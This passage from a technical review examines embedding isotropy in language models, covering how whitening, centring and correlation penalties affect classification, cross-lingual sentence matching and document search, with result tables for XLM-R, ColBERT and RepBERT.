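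Meyer and Buys also tried penalties during instruction tuning. They dropped the experiment because instruction tuning, with or without a penalty, did not reliably improve scores in these languages, which have few good training examples. So penalties remain untested in instruction tuning, the use most readers would have in mind.

Large models often train on only a few texts at a time, too few for a correlation penalty on sentence vectors to work. Meyer and Buys's set-up solves this problem by computing I-STAR on 1,000 token vectors per step, which even a few texts can provide.

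### Why ranking differs from classification

The whitening results showed that a classifier with enough examples can learn to compensate for uneven vectors. Similarity search usually applies a fixed formula, such as the cosine, so unevenness in the vectors directly affects its results.

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the frozen token vectors of RoBERTa and of Mamba-130M, a small language model that uses a running state instead of attention. A small trained classifier reached 84.4 percent on film-review sentiment with Mamba's vectors and 87.7 percent with RoBERTa's. When they ranked sentence pairs by cosine, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.24 for Mamba, against 0.65 for RoBERTa. The tasks differ, so geometry may not explain the whole gap, but a classifier can evidently work with vectors whose cosines match human ratings poorly. It even reached 79.0 percent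 on Mamba's raw internal state, where the mean cosine between sentences was above 0.999.

A high mean cosine is less harmful to ranking than it looks, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every vector is the sum of a long shared vector of length M and a small deviation, a for the query and b for a candidate, both perpendicular to the shared vector. Then

cosine ≈ 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2M²)

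When the shared vector is long, all the cosines are close to 1, but the order is not random, because the candidate whose deviation is nearest to the query's still ranks first. Centring can change the order because it ranks candidates by the angle between deviations instead of the distance. For example, suppose the query's deviation is (1,0). Before centring, a candidate at (1,1) ranks above one at (3,0) because it is closer to the query. After centring, the candidate at (3,0) ranks first because it has the same angle as the query. *A Systematic Comparison* fits this account, since subtracting the mean before finding each token's nearest neighbours changed its measure of how much languages mix by only 0.003 on average.

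Wide directions unrelated to relevance, such as the word-frequency axis in the whitening example, do more damage because they can dominate every distance.

### Matching sentences across languages

The difference between two languages can be such a direction. If all Arabic sentences are shifted from the English ones by a vector c, an Arabic query has the form a + c, and its squared distance to an English candidate b is

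‖a − b‖² + 2c·(a − b) + ‖c‖²

Only the first term and −2c·b vary between candidates, so English sentences that lie towards the Arabic side get a bonus regardless of their meaning.

Hämmerl and colleagues found this kind of separation in XLM-R, where Arabic and English sentences formed almost separate clouds in a two-dimensional plot. Removing the directions of greatest variance within each cluster raised the accuracy of finding translations by more than 20 points for Arabic and Bengali, but by only about 5 for German. Whitening gave similar results overall, with a larger average gain for models that started out less isotropic.

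| Model | Mean cosine before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4 | 70.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.73 | 37.5 | 45.1 |
| XLM-R trained on translated sentences | 0.35 | 85.2 | 87.4 |

Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the last row gives reason for caution. Training on translations made that model much more isotropic and far more accurate without an isotropy penalty, and whitening then improved it only slightly.

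Contrastive training should behave similarly, since each text is in effect its own class. A batch of 256 texts can push vectors along up to 255 directions, and the next batch supplies new ones. An isotropy penalty would largely duplicate this effect, which is consistent with the earlier finding that whitening did not help SimCSE, a contrastively trained sentence encoder.

### Search models

Jung and colleagues tested whitening on two search models, ColBERT and RepBERT. RepBERT adds up each text's token vectors and compares the query's sum with the document's, so the researchers could whiten either the token vectors or the sums. The table gives NDCG@10 on three collections.

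| Collection | ColBERT | ColBERT, whitened | RepBERT | RepBERT, tokens whitened | RepBERT, sums whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.330 | 0.388 | 0.406 |
| Robust04 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.344 | 0.373 | 0.347 |
| ClueWeb09b | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.219 |

Whitening helped in every case, and it also helped ColBERT in all six combinations of training on one collection and testing on another. RepBERT, the weaker model, gained more, but even with whitening it trailed plain ColBERT on all three collections, so the choice of model mattered more than whitening. Jung and colleagues suggest that whitening tokens worked better on Robust04 and ClueWeb09b because the queries there are short lists of keywords.

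Isotropy may not be the whole explanation either. Jung and colleagues also tried NICE, an invertible network of the kind used in flow calibration. On MS-MARCO, NICE barely changed ColBERT's partition score, from 0.611 to 0.636, while whitening raised it to 0.918. Yet NICE raised NDCG@10 to 0.622, achieving four fifths of the gain from whitening.

These experiments tested reordering lists of candidate documents, not searching whole collections. Each training example was a triplet of a query, a relevant document and an irrelevant one. Current embedding models built on large language models typically train against many irrelevant texts at once. This spreads their vectors more, so whitening probably helps them less. The mixed results for newer embedding models, some of which lost accuracy under full whitening, are consistent with this.

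For search, whitening can also test whether a penalty is worth trying, without retraining the model. The test needs only a sample of stored vectors and a set of queries with known answers. It compares search results from the plain vectors, from centred vectors, and from whitened vectors that keep only the wider directions. If neither centring nor whitening improves the results, the model probably has few irrelevant wide directions, and a penalty would have little to fix. If one of them does, using it means transforming the queries and every document vector in the index.

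### How far the evidence has to stretch

Each likely use has a nearest experiment, and the distance between them varies a good deal.

| Use | Nearest test | What differs | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model | Correlation penalty on BERT and RoBERTa, for recognising intents | About 70 times as many parameters, 4,096 dimensions instead of 768 | Plain fine-tuning, with probes for any other task that matters |
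| Instruction tuning | Meyer and Buys, up to 12 billion parameters | Continued pretraining instead of instructions, only African languages | Varied answers, and a penalty on changes in predictions |
| LoRA fine-tuning | None that measures spread | Only the algebra of a single adapter applies | Keep the adapter separate |
| Search with a trained embedding model | Jung and colleagues, BERT-base | Whitening instead of a penalty, few irrelevant documents per query | Whiten stored vectors and compare |
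| Matching languages with a general pretrained model | Hämmerl and colleagues, XLM-R | Older masked-word models, not generative ones | Whitening, or training on translations if they exist |

The first row requires the most extrapolation. The correlation penalty's best results came from frozen BERT-type models that had to learn each new intent from two messages. A user of a large generative model could put those messages in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, so a penalty would have to beat that baseline as well as plain fine-tuning.
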